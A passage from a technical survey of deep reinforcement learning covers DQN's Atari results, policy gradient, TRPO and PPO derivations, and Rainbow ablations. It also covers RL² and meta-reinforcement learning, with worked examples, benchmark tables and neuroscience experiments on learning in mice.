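| Beam Rider | 354 | 996 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
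| Breakout | 1.2 | 5.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 129 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −19 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 614 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 665 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 268 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat both earlier learners on every game and the human on Breakout, Enduro and Pong. Its lead over the earlier learners is striking because their hand-designed features included a good deal of knowledge about the screen. For example, the features treated each of the 128 colours as a separate channel, which helps to distinguish objects because many Atari games give each type of object its own colour. An evolved agent with a hand-made object detector scored higher than DQN on Space Invaders, though only when each agent's single best episode was compared.

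Researchers usually compare scores across games by setting a random player at 0% and a human player at 100%. On this scale, DQN reached 560% on Breakout and 53% on Beam Rider, but only 6 to 11% on Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Mnih and colleagues attributed the low scores to the need for long-term strategies.

The 2015 version of DQN was trained on 49 games, with 200 million frames for each. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*, reported that DQN outscored earlier learning methods on 43 games and exceeded 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29. One algorithm with the same settings could therefore learn many games, but it learned each from scratch, so an agent trained on Breakout had no knowledge it could use in Pong.

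### Learning the policy directly

DQN has to compare the values of all possible actions. This works for 18 joystick actions, but a robot's motor commands are continuous, so there are infinitely many to compare. Policy gradient methods avoid the comparison by adjusting the policy directly. A network with weights $\theta$ outputs the action probabilities $\pi_\theta(a|s)$, and the agent changes $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return.

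The difficulty is finding this direction without a model of the environment. Let $\tau$ be an episode, $G(\tau)$ its return and $P_\theta(\tau)$ its probability under the policy. The expected return is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,G(\tau)$$

Since the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log P = \nabla P / P$, the gradient of $P$ equals $P\,\nabla \log P$. Therefore

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,G(\tau)\,\nabla\log P_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[G(\tau)\,\nabla\log P_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

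This is an average over episodes, so the agent can estimate it by playing. The probability of an episode is a product of the starting state's probability, the policy's probabilities for each action and the environment's probabilities for each transition. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on $\theta$:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[G(\tau)\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\right]$$

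The transition probabilities have dropped out. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, runs an episode, computes the expression in brackets and moves $\theta$ in that direction. After a high return, every action in the episode becomes more likely. Practical versions multiply each action's term only by the rewards that follow it, because an action can't affect earlier rewards.

The estimate is right on average but very noisy. Suppose an agent chooses once between A, which gives a reward of 10, and B, which gives a reward of 11. A single weight controls the probability of B, which starts at one half. With a step size of 0.1, choosing B changes the weight by $0.1 \times 11 \times 0.5 = 0.55$ and choosing A changes it by −0.5. The average change is 0.025 in favour of B, but each step is at least twenty times larger and depends mostly on which action the agent tried.

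The remedy is to subtract a baseline from the return. With a baseline of 10.5, B has a return of 0.5 and A has a return of −0.5. Choosing B now raises the weight by 0.025, and so does choosing A, because a negative return makes A less likely. The average is the same as before and the noise has gone. This works for any baseline $b$ that doesn't depend on the action, because the action probabilities always sum to 1:

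$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\,b = b\,\nabla\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s) = 0$$

### Actor-critic methods

A natural baseline is the value of the state. The advantage of an action, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, measures how much better the action is than what the policy does on average. In the corridor, cell 3 is worth 0.9 to a robot that always goes right, and a first step to the left is worth 0.729, so the advantage of "left" is −0.171.

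An actor-critic method learns both a policy, the actor, and a value function, the critic. The critic can provide more than a baseline. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, explains, the agent also bootstraps from it, which reduces the noise and speeds up learning. The simplest estimate of the advantage is the TD error, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. It needs only one step of experience, but it is wrong whenever the critic is wrong. Generalised advantage estimation relies less on the critic by adding later TD errors, with a parameter $\lambda$ that works as in TD($\lambda$):

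$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Policy gradients need data from the current policy, so an agent can't simply learn from a memory of old games. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) ran several copies of the agent in parallel. The copies are in different parts of the game at any moment, so their combined data are varied without replaying old games. The actor-critic version, A3C, beat the best Atari results of the time in half the training time, using an ordinary multi-core processor instead of the graphics card its competitors used. It also learned continuous motor control and how to navigate random 3D mazes.

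### How far to move the policy

A bad update does more harm in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, where the training data stay the same. If a policy gets much worse, it also collects worse data, and the agent may not recover. The gradient gives the direction of improvement but not how large an update is safe.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, derived a limit. They start from an estimate of how well a new policy $\pi$ would do, based on the states that the old policy visits:

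$$L(\pi) = J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \sum_s \rho_{\text{old}}(s)\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,A_{\text{old}}(s,a)$$

where $\rho_{\text{old}}(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$, with later visits discounted. The estimate ignores the fact that a new policy will visit different states. For small changes this hardly matters, and the error grows with the difference between the policies. The usual measure of that difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The true return satisfies

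$$J(\pi) \ge L(\pi) - C\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s)\right), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in absolute value. An agent that maximises the right-hand side at every step can never get worse.

In practice this guarantee is too cautious to use. With a discount factor of 0.99 and advantages of at most 1, $C$ is 39,600, while the estimated gain can't exceed 100. A change with a KL divergence above about 0.0025 therefore has no guarantee of improvement. Raising the probability of one of two actions from 50% to 54% already exceeds that limit. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) drops the penalty and maximises $L$ while keeping the average KL divergence below a chosen limit. It uses the average instead of the maximum because a separate condition for every state would be impractical. The proof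 no longer holds after these changes, but in experiments the policies still tended to improve steadily. TRPO learned simulated swimming, hopping and walking, and played Atari games from images. The bound is still used as a starting point, for example in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), which applies it to language models.

TRPO is complicated to implement. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted similar reliability from ordinary gradient descent. Let $u$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises

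$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(u\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(u,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\right)\right]$$

The clip function replaces values of $u$ outside the range with the nearest limit, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. If an action has an old probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage, raising its probability increases the objective until the probability reaches 0.6, where $u = 1.2$. Beyond that the objective is flat, so the action contributes no gradient. If the advantage is negative, the objective becomes flat once the probability falls to 0.4. The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If the probability of a bad action has risen to 0.7, the unclipped term is smaller, so the gradient still pushes the probability back down. Updates for other states can still move $u$ outside the range, but clipping lets the agent take many gradient steps on the same batch of data.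 Taking that many steps with the plain gradient often ruins the policy.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* tested clipping on seven simulated robots, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without any limit on policy changes, the average score was −0.39, largely because one robot ended up far worse than random. Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ scored 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty scored 0.74. The paper chose $\epsilon$ on the same tasks, so the score for clipping may be slightly too high, but the version without a limit clearly failed. Results on 49 Atari games were more mixed. PPO won 30 games and ACER, an actor-critic method with replay, won 18 when ranked by average reward over all of training, but ACER led 28 to 19 when only the last 100 episodes counted. PPO's simplicity helped make it a standard method, and related methods such as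 GRPO were later used to train language models. LPO later replaced PPO's clipping term with a learned function.

### Rainbow

Meanwhile, other researchers were fixing problems with DQN. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) showed that DQN shared Q-learning's tendency to overestimate action values, sometimes substantially, even in games without randomness. By 2017 researchers had identified many such problems and proposed fixes. In *Rainbow* (2017), Hessel, Modayil and colleagues combined six of these fixes in one agent, then removed each in turn to see what it contributed.

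| Extension | What it changes | Effect of removing it from Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised replay | Replays transitions with large errors more often | Large drop in median score |
| Multi-step targets | Adds up three rewards before bootstrapping | Large drop in median score |
| Distributional learning | Predicts probabilities for 51 possible returns, where DQN predicts only the average | No difference for 40 million frames, then a lower score |
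| Noisy Nets | Replaces $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration with noise in the network, whose strength is learned | Lower median, but better scores in some games |
| Dueling network | Computes state values and advantages separately | No significant change in the median |
| Double Q-learning | Uses one network to pick the next action and the other to evaluate it | Little change in the median |

Across 57 games, the median score was 79% of human level for DQN, 164% for the best agent with a single extension and 223% for Rainbow. Rainbow needed 7 million frames to match DQN's final result. When episodes began from positions in human games, Rainbow's median fell to 153%, which suggests that it had partly adapted to the situations its own play produced.

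The ablations show how much these fixes depend on one another. Double Q-learning had raised DQN's median score from 79% to 117%, but it made little difference within Rainbow. The likely reason, according to Hessel and colleagues, is that their distributional method allowed only returns between −10 and 10. True returns were often higher, so the agent was already underestimating values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that later work on smaller benchmarks found different interactions between the components.

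People had invented all six extensions and also tuned the combination. The team could not search the many settings exhaustively, so they started from published values and adjusted the most sensitive ones by hand. They tried targets of one, three and five steps and chose three. The researchers were in effect the outer loop, changing the learning algorithm, measuring how well it learned 57 games, and keeping what helped.

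By this time networks were learning the features, the value function and the policy. People still chose the targets, the losses, nearly all the hyperparameters and the exploration rules, although Noisy Nets learned the strength of its exploration noise. Designers also shaped the game experience by choosing the image size, the number of times each action was repeated and how rewards were clipped.

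All these Atari scores are now out of date. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a few games long remained hard to play well, but that a system from 2020 succeeded on all 57. DQN itself does better in recent runs than its old median of 79% might suggest. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) reports an average of 189% of human level for DQN, but this is a geometric mean, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

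### Why learning was so slow

The agents needed enormous amounts of practice to reach high scores. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) compared the 2015 version of DQN with the professional tester, who had practised each game for about two hours. DQN's 200 million frames amount to about 924 hours per game, almost 500 times as much, even before counting the replays. In Frostbite, a game about building an igloo, DQN still scored less than 10% of the human level. A better agent from 2016 reached about 46% after 231 hours, but after two hours it was below 3.5%, compared with about 1.5% for random play. Rainbow's 7 million frames are far fewer than DQN's 200 million, but still amount to 32 hours of play.

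The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the tester had probably played similar games before and had a lifetime of experience with moving objects, while DQN started with random weights. But this difference also partly explains the gap.

In *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow*, Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues (2019) agree that the first wave of deep RL learned slowly, and they attribute this to small weight changes and weak prior assumptions. Gradient descent has to change the weights in small steps (DQN's step size was 0.00025), because large ones would overwrite what the network had learned and make it generalise worse. A single informative experience therefore has little effect on what the agent does next.

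The networks' assumptions are weak because the networks are flexible. A generic network can represent an enormous range of patterns, and with random weights it has no knowledge that narrows them down, so it takes a lot of data to rule out the wrong ones. A learner that considers only a few possibilities can find the right one much faster, provided it is among them. For example, a robot that knows the dock is at one end of the corridor or the other can find out which by visiting either end once.

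One way to compensate for small learning steps is to record past situations and the outcome of each action. In a new situation, the agent looks up the most similar ones and picks the action that turned out best, so even a single experience can influence its next decision. Botvinick and colleagues call this episodic deep RL. The method still depends on slow learning, because the network has to learn which situations count as similar.

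An agent's assumptions can come from its designer, as with the convolutional filters in DQN, or from experience with related tasks. Botvinick and colleagues favour experience as a general source. In meta-RL, the outer loop builds the assumptions learned from that experience into the agent.

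## 2016: RL² and recurrent networks that learn to reinforcement learn

### Earlier work on learning to learn

The idea of a learner that improves how it learns is much older than deep RL. Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote his 1987 diploma thesis, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning*, on it. The subtitle mentions a "meta-meta-... hook". A procedure that improves a learning algorithm is itself a learning algorithm, so another procedure could improve it, and so on.

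The direct ancestor of RL² is a method that Sepp Hochreiter and two colleagues published in 2001. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes how it works. At each step, a recurrent network receives a number $x$ and the correct $y$ for the previous step, and has to output the $y$ that matches the new $x$. Each sequence uses a different function from the same family, such as $y = ax$ with a new value of $a$ for each sequence. The network can only guess at the first step. If it then sees that the answer for $x = 2$ was 6, it has enough information to answer 15 for $x = 5$. Backpropagation trains the weights over many such sequences. After enough training, the network keeps improving within each new sequence even with its weights frozen, because it stores what it has learned about $a$ in its hidden state.

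This is supervised learning, because someone supplies the correct answer after every step. Late in 2016, two groups independently extended the method to reinforcement learning: Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, and Duan, Schulman and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI, in *RL²* (2016).

### How RL² works

RL² is the method outlined earlier in which a recurrent network learns new tasks in its hidden state. At each step the network receives the current state $s_t$, the previous action $a_{t-1}$, the reward $r_{t-1}$ that followed, and a flag $d_{t-1}$ that is 1 if an episode has just ended. It combines these with its hidden state $h_{t-1}$ and outputs a new hidden state and the probabilities of the next action:

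$$(\pi_t, h_t) = f_\theta(s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, d_{t-1}, h_{t-1})$$

The network needs the reward as a measure of its performance, and it needs the action to link that reward to what it did. Without the reward input, Wang's agents performed at chance level on bandit tasks. The termination flag lets the network distinguish a return to the start from an ordinary move.

RL² keeps the hidden state from one episode to the next, so a robot that found the dock in cell 1 can go straight back there in the second episode. It resets the hidden state when a new trial begins, because the dock may have moved.

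The outer loop maximises the expected discounted reward over the whole trial, which is the objective given earlier with $K = 0$. Duan and colleagues used TRPO, the trust-region method, with a second recurrent network as the baseline. TRPO treats the trial as one long episode, and the set-up does not specify how the network should learn within it.

Training requires a lot of data. For the bandit tasks below, it ran for up to 1,000 iterations with a batch size of 250,000. If the batch size counts single steps, as is usual, it took up to 250 million pulls to train an agent that learns within a few hundred pulls.

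### RL² against hand-designed algorithms

In a multi-armed bandit, the agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms, and each arm pays 1 with its own unknown probability. The agent has to balance exploration, which means pulling arms to find out how well they pay, against exploitation of the arm that looks best. Duan and colleagues drew every arm's probability uniformly between 0 and 1 and compared RL² with several algorithms from the bandit literature:

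- Thompson sampling draws a plausible payment probability for each arm from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw.
- UCB1 adds a bonus to each arm's average payment. The bonus is $c\sqrt{2\log t/T_i}$, where $t$ is the number of pulls so far, $T_i$ is the number for arm $i$ and $c$ is a setting, so it is largest for arms the agent has rarely tried.
- The Gittins index gives each arm a score that includes the value of learning about it. With a discount factor of 0.9, an untried arm has an expected payment of 0.5 but an index of about 0.70, because the agent can keep pulling it if it turns out well. Pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal if the game never ends and later rewards count for less.

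The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 bandits.

| Pulls | Arms | Random | Thompson | UCB1 | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

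The comparison was fair to the hand-designed algorithms because Duan and colleagues tuned those algorithms' settings separately for each row and gave the Bayesian ones the true distribution of arms. RL² still matched or slightly beat them in short games. It can beat even the Gittins index there because the game ends after a known number of pulls, which makes late exploration pointless, and because computing the index involves approximations.

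With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² collected a total reward of 438.9, well short of the Gittins index's 463.7. The best of 50 arms gives a reward of 1 with a probability of about 0.98 on average, so an agent that knew the best arm from the start would collect about 490.

Either the network could not represent a strategy as good as the Gittins index, or TRPO had failed to find the right weights. To find out which, Duan and colleagues used supervised learning to train the same architecture to imitate games played with the Gittins index. On new bandits, the imitator performed as well as the index. The network could therefore represent the better strategy, but TRPO, the outer-loop algorithm, had failed to find it.

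Imitation is a much easier problem because the imitator sees the right action at every step, while TRPO has to infer from hundreds of noisy rewards which early pulls were worth making. The discount factor of 0.99 may have added to the difficulty, since it gives a reward 400 pulls away less than 2% of the weight of an immediate one, and training therefore undervalues information whose benefits come late. In this case, the quality of the learned algorithm depended on the hand-designed algorithm that trained it.

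The second set of tasks consisted of random MDPs with 10 states, 5 actions, and 10-step episodes. The strongest competitors were BEB, which adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, and OPSRL, an optimistic version of Thompson sampling for MDPs.

| Episodes in the trial | RL² | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 156.2 | 150.2 (BEB) |
| 25 | 445.7 | 427.8 (BEB) |
| 50 | 936.1 | 930.7 (OPSRL) |
| 75 | 1,428.8 | 1,449.2 (OPSRL) |
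| 100 | 1,913.7 | 1,973.9 (OPSRL) |

Ten episodes give the agent 100 steps, an average of two for each combination of state and action. That isn't enough for a good estimate of the whole MDP, so the agent does better if it stops exploring early. Duan and colleagues think RL² learned to do this, while the competing algorithms kept exploring for too long. As trials got longer, the outer loop's problem became harder and RL²'s advantage disappeared.

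### Mazes

To test whether the method would work with images, Duan and colleagues put the agent in random 3D mazes with a randomly placed target. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 per step and 0.001 for hitting a wall. The maze and the target's position stayed the same for two episodes, so a good agent should explore in the first and go straight to the target in the second.

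In 1,000 new small mazes, the agent's average successful route shortened from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second. The second route was at least as short as the first in 91.7% of mazes. In mazes larger than any in training, the average fell from 180.1 to 151.8 steps, and the second route was at least as short as the first in 71.4% of mazes. The agent found the target in at least 95% of episodes in both maze sizes.

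These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly with the random starting weights. Even the best agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again. When it had more than two episodes, it kept most of its improvement but did not improve further, and its routes in the small mazes became slightly longer, at 42.6 to 43.9 steps. A hand-coded algorithm such as Q-learning can keep improving over thousands of episodes, but two-episode trials do not train a network to do so.

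### Tasks with a shared structure

Duan's bandits and MDPs had little structure to exploit, since knowing about one arm revealed nothing about the others. Wang and colleagues focused on families of tasks with shared structure, where a learned algorithm should have the greatest advantage over general-purpose ones. They trained their networks with an advantage actor-critic method.

Suppose a bandit has two arms. One pays with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The first pull is a guess with an expected payment of 0.5. If the agent pulls the left arm and it pays, the probability that left is the good arm becomes

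$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

The expected payment from pulling left again is then

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

If the left arm doesn't pay, the same calculation gives 0.82 for the right arm. Either way, a learner that knows the structure expects 0.82 on its second pull.

A learner that assumes the arms are independent, and that each probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, responds differently. After a payment from the left arm, it estimates 2/3 for left and still 1/2 for right. It has learned nothing about the right arm, so it has a reason to try it. UCB, for example, tries every arm at least once. But after the left arm pays, the right arm's expected payment is only 0.18, so trying it earns 0.64 less on average than pulling the left arm again. A learner that knows the structure never needs to try an arm just to learn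 about it, because either arm gives it the same information.

This bandit belongs to what Wang and colleagues call the easy set. In their medium set the probabilities were 0.75 and 0.25, in the hard set 0.6 and 0.4, and in the uniform set any pair that adds up to 1. They trained agents on each of these sets and on independent arms, then tested every agent on all five. Agents trained on correlated arms did better on correlated arms than the agent trained on independent arms, but worse on independent ones. The agents showed some generalisation between the correlated sets. Those trained on the easy or medium set did well on the uniform and hard sets, whereas those trained on the hard set did relatively poorly in the other tests.

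**Giving up reward for information.** In another bandit with eleven arms, nine gave a reward of 1 and one, the target, gave 5. The eleventh arm always gave a tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.2 meant that the target was arm 2. Each game had five pulls. Pulling the eleventh arm first and then the target four times earns 20.55 on average. Trying the other ten arms until one gives 5, and then staying with it, earns only 11 on average. The trained network learned to pull the eleventh arm once and then go to the target. Thompson sampling can't find this strategy even with the correct beliefs, because it only pulls arms that might have the highest reward, and the eleventh arm's reward is always lower than the target's.

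Neuroscientists use the two-step task to distinguish model-free learning, which repeats actions that were followed by reward, from model-based learning, which uses knowledge of which states each action leads to. In Wang's version, action 1 leads to state X with probability 0.75 and to state Y with probability 0.25, and action 2 has the opposite probabilities. One state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Suppose the agent takes action 2, happens to reach X, which is less likely than Y, and receives a reward. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat action 2, whereas a model-based learner switches to action 1, which leads to X more often.

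The trained network switched, although the actor-critic method that trained it was model-free. Neuroscientists usually classify such switching as model-based behaviour. However, a model-free learner can behave the same way if its representation of the state includes the right facts about recent events, and Wang and colleagues suspect that their network worked this way. The experiment shows that the learned algorithm behaves differently from the one that trained it, but it does not show that the network plans.

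**The Harlow task.** In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow showed monkeys two objects, one of which always had food under it. After several rounds he replaced them with two new objects. Experienced monkeys had to guess in the first round, but chose correctly from the second round on. Wang and colleagues built a version with photographs on a simulated screen. The agent had to turn its view towards one of two pictures and received 1 for the rewarded picture and −1 for the other. The pictures swapped sides at random. In tests with pictures they had never seen, successful agents chose the rewarded one every time from the second round on, whatever they had picked in the first. The best architecture had two recurrent layers, and with its best settings 43% of training runs reached this level, compared with 26% for a single layer.

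### Why the result is close to Bayes-optimal

A Bayes-optimal agent starts with the correct probabilities for the tasks it may face, updates them by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives, and acts to maximize expected return, counting the value of what it will learn. The exact calculation is impractical for most task distributions. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why training on sampled tasks approximates this calculation without anyone having to write it down.

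The argument is easiest to follow for prediction. For example, an agent might face 1,000 tasks from the 0.9/0.1 family and pull the left arm first in each.

1. In 500 tasks the left arm is the good one, and it pays in 450 of them. In the other 500 it pays in 50.
2. So there are 500 tasks in which the first pull paid, and the left arm is the good one in 450 of those.
3. If the agent pulls left again in these 500 tasks, the arm pays in $450 \times 0.9 + 50 \times 0.1 = 410$ of them, which is 82%.

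The network receives the same history in all 500 tasks, so it must make the same prediction in all of them. The prediction with the lowest average error is 0.82. Bayes' rule gave the same number, although training only draws tasks and reduces errors.

In general, let $m$ be a task with probability $p(m)$, let $x$ be a sequence of observations, and let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that the network gives to the sequence. With the usual logarithmic loss, the average loss over tasks is

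$$-\sum_m p(m)\sum_x P(x|m)\log\pi(x) = -\sum_x P(x)\log\pi(x), \qquad P(x) = \sum_m p(m)P(x|m)$$

The two sides are equal because the network does not receive $m$, so $\pi(x)$ is the same for every task. The loss is lowest when $\pi(x) = P(x)$. The network's prediction for the next observation is then

$$P(x_t|x_{<t}) = \sum_m P(m|x_{<t})\,P(x_t|m,x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the observations before step $t$. The weights $P(m|x_{<t})$ are the updated probabilities that Bayes' rule would give.

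The argument also applies to actions if expected return replaces prediction loss. The outer loop of RL² maximises average return over the task distribution, and an agent that achieves the maximum using only its history is by definition Bayes-optimal for that distribution. This agent is harder to find than the best predictor because nobody can supply the correct actions during training, so the outer loop has to improve the policy while the policy generates the data.

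The hidden state only has to store a summary of the history that is sufficient for choosing the next action. For the 0.9/0.1 bandit, a single number is enough. Let $d$ be the number of pulls that favoured the left arm (a success on the left or a failure on the right) minus the number that favoured the right arm. The odds that left is the good arm are $9^d$ to 1. For two independent arms, the agent needs the number of successes and the number of failures on each.

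The result depends on the strong assumptions that the network can represent the optimal strategy, that its memory is large enough, and that training reaches the optimum. The last assumption failed on Duan's bandits with 50 arms.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits whose optimal solutions could be calculated. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents. To compare their internal workings, Mikulik and colleagues trained a second network to translate the states of one agent into those of the other and checked whether the translated states produced the same outputs. Translating from the trained networks to the Bayes-optimal agents worked well, but the reverse was less reliable, probably because the networks' states contain unnecessary details. For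 instance, a Bayes-optimal coin predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a trained network may not be.

The evidence is good for these small tasks, where training can reach the optimum. Mikulik and colleagues point out that the network may not be able to reach it in more complex tasks, and they leave open what kind of suboptimal agent then results.

### Outside the training distribution

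Bayes-optimal behaviour is optimal only for the distribution it assumes. Suppose an agent that is optimal for the 0.9/0.1 family plays a bandit whose left arm pays with probability 0.6 and whose right arm pays with probability 0.8. It starts with the left arm and wins more often than it loses. Under its assumptions, each win is strong evidence that left is the good arm. If $d$ reaches 20, the odds are $9^{20}$ to 1, or about $10^{19}$ to 1, and the agent has no reason to try the right arm. If it breaks ties at random and plays for ever, it settles permanently on the worse arm about 23% of the time. An ordinary bandit algorithm with no knowledge of the family would keep trying both arms and eventually find the better one. This is an extreme version of what Wang and colleagues observed when they tested their agents on independent arms.

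Another weakness is that a trained network approximates the Bayes-optimal agent only on histories like those in training. Its response to other histories depends on how it generalises. Ortega and colleagues give the example of sequences longer than the training trials, and they list generalisation to new task distributions as an open problem. Some networks do generalise well. Mikulik's networks trained on 20 steps and still behaved almost optimally over 30 in the examples shown, and Duan's agent found most targets in larger mazes. But the theory doesn't predict these successes or limit how badly a network can do elsewhere. Q-learning's convergence proof, in contrast, covers every finite MDP that meets its conditions, though convergence can require an enormous amount of experience.

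### Giving early exploration its credit

RL² also faces the difficulty that exploration often reduces reward now and helps only later. Suppose a trial has two episodes, and each ends when the agent reaches a goal or finds an empty corner. The agent knows of a goal worth 1. In half of the tasks, an unexplored corner has a goal worth 1.4, and in the other half it is empty. Going to the known goal twice gives 2. Exploring first gives an average of 0.7 in the first episode and 1.2 in the second, a total of 1.9, so an agent that maximises the total shouldn't explore. If only the second episode counts, exploring is better because it gives an average of 1.2 instead of 1.

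*Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Stadie, Yang and colleagues, 2018) changed RL² accordingly. Its version, E-RL², divides each trial into exploration episodes and later ones. The network still receives all the rewards as inputs, but the outer loop sets rewards from the exploration episodes to zero when it computes the gradient. Actions in those episodes therefore get credit only for the rewards they make possible later. This is the outer-loop objective with $K$ equal to the number of exploration episodes.

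They applied a related idea to MAML, which learns starting weights. Let $\bar\tau$ be the exploratory data that the agent collects with its starting weights $\theta$, let $\theta'$ be the weights after it has learned from those data, and let $\tau$ be a later episode with return $G(\tau)$. The gradient of the expected later return has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[G(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta'}(\tau) + G(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\bar\tau)\right]$$

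The first part of the gradient improves the agent's behaviour after its update. The second makes exploratory behaviour more likely if it led to a good update. MAML's original gradient left out the second part, so it did not credit exploration for the data it produced. Stadie and colleagues call the corrected version E-MAML. They expected it to explore more, but say this interpretation is not settled.

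They tested the methods on Krazy World, a grid with eight types of square, including goals, ice, locked squares and squares that kill the agent. The colours and the effects of the controls change from task to task, so the agent has to find out what everything does. E-RL² had the best final score, and E-MAML learned fastest at first. Plain RL² did poorly. It typically found one goal and then stopped exploring, even though a grid could have several. In a second test, on 20-by-20 mazes, E-RL² solved many mazes, while RL² solved one only occasionally.

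However, the scoring favoured E-RL². Stadie and colleagues gave the recurrent agents three episodes to explore and counted only the fourth and fifth, which is very close to what E-RL² optimises. RL² had trained to earn reward in every episode. The results show that an agent explores better when early failures are not penalised. They don't show that E-RL² would earn more in total if every episode counted, and in the example above it would earn less.

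### The prefrontal cortex hypothesis

Wang and colleagues had used tasks from neuroscience and animal psychology, and they later proposed that the brain learns in a similar way. In their account, dopamine signals act like the errors of an RL algorithm and slowly change the connections in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The network then learns new tasks quickly through its activity, without further changes to its connections. The initial support came from simulations in which trained networks reproduced patterns from experiments. These results show that the mechanism could explain the data, but not that the brain uses it.

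Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested the idea in mice. A mouse chose between two spouts, one of which was more likely to deliver water, and the better side changed every 60 to 80 choices. Over weeks of training, the mice got better at following the changes. The hypothesis predicts that the slow improvement across sessions requires changes in connections, while the fast adjustment from one choice to the next requires only activity. Hattori and colleagues looked at the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, and did three experiments:

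- They used a light-activated protein to block the strengthening of connections during training. Five mice with the protein learned more slowly than five control mice.
- They blocked it in five other mice that had already mastered the task. This had no detectable effect on how they adjusted their choices.
- They briefly silenced the region in trained mice on about 13% of choices. On those choices, the mice largely stopped taking past rewards into account.

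These results fit the prediction well. They are much stronger evidence than the simulations, because the experiments interfered with each mechanism separately. The groups were small, though. The protein blocks only one form of plasticity, so faster changes in connections could still contribute to the choice-by-choice learning. Blocking plasticity also slowed the mice's learning without stopping it, which suggests that other regions or mechanisms are involved.

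Hattori and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the same task, keeping the weights fixed within each session of 500 choices. Both the mice and the networks learned to favour the side that had recently given more water. Once water is assigned to a spout, it stays there until the animal collects it, so a spout is more likely to have water the longer it goes unvisited. The networks learned to take advantage of this by alternating between the sides, but the mice did not.

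## 2017 to 2021: learning the starting point, the settings and the loss

RL² puts the whole inner loop into a network's memory. From 2017, other researchers kept gradient descent on the agent's weights as the inner loop and learned individual parts of it: the starting weights, settings such as the discount factor, the loss, and in 2020 the prediction targets. Most of these methods use a meta-gradient, the derivative of the agent's later performance with respect to the learned part, taken through the agent's own updates.

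### A learned starting point

With MAML, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, left the update rule as it was and learned the weights it starts from. Let $L_m(\theta)$ be the loss on task $m$, which in RL is minus the expected return. MAML looks for the starting weights that minimise

$$\sum_m L_m\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla L_m(\theta)\big)$$

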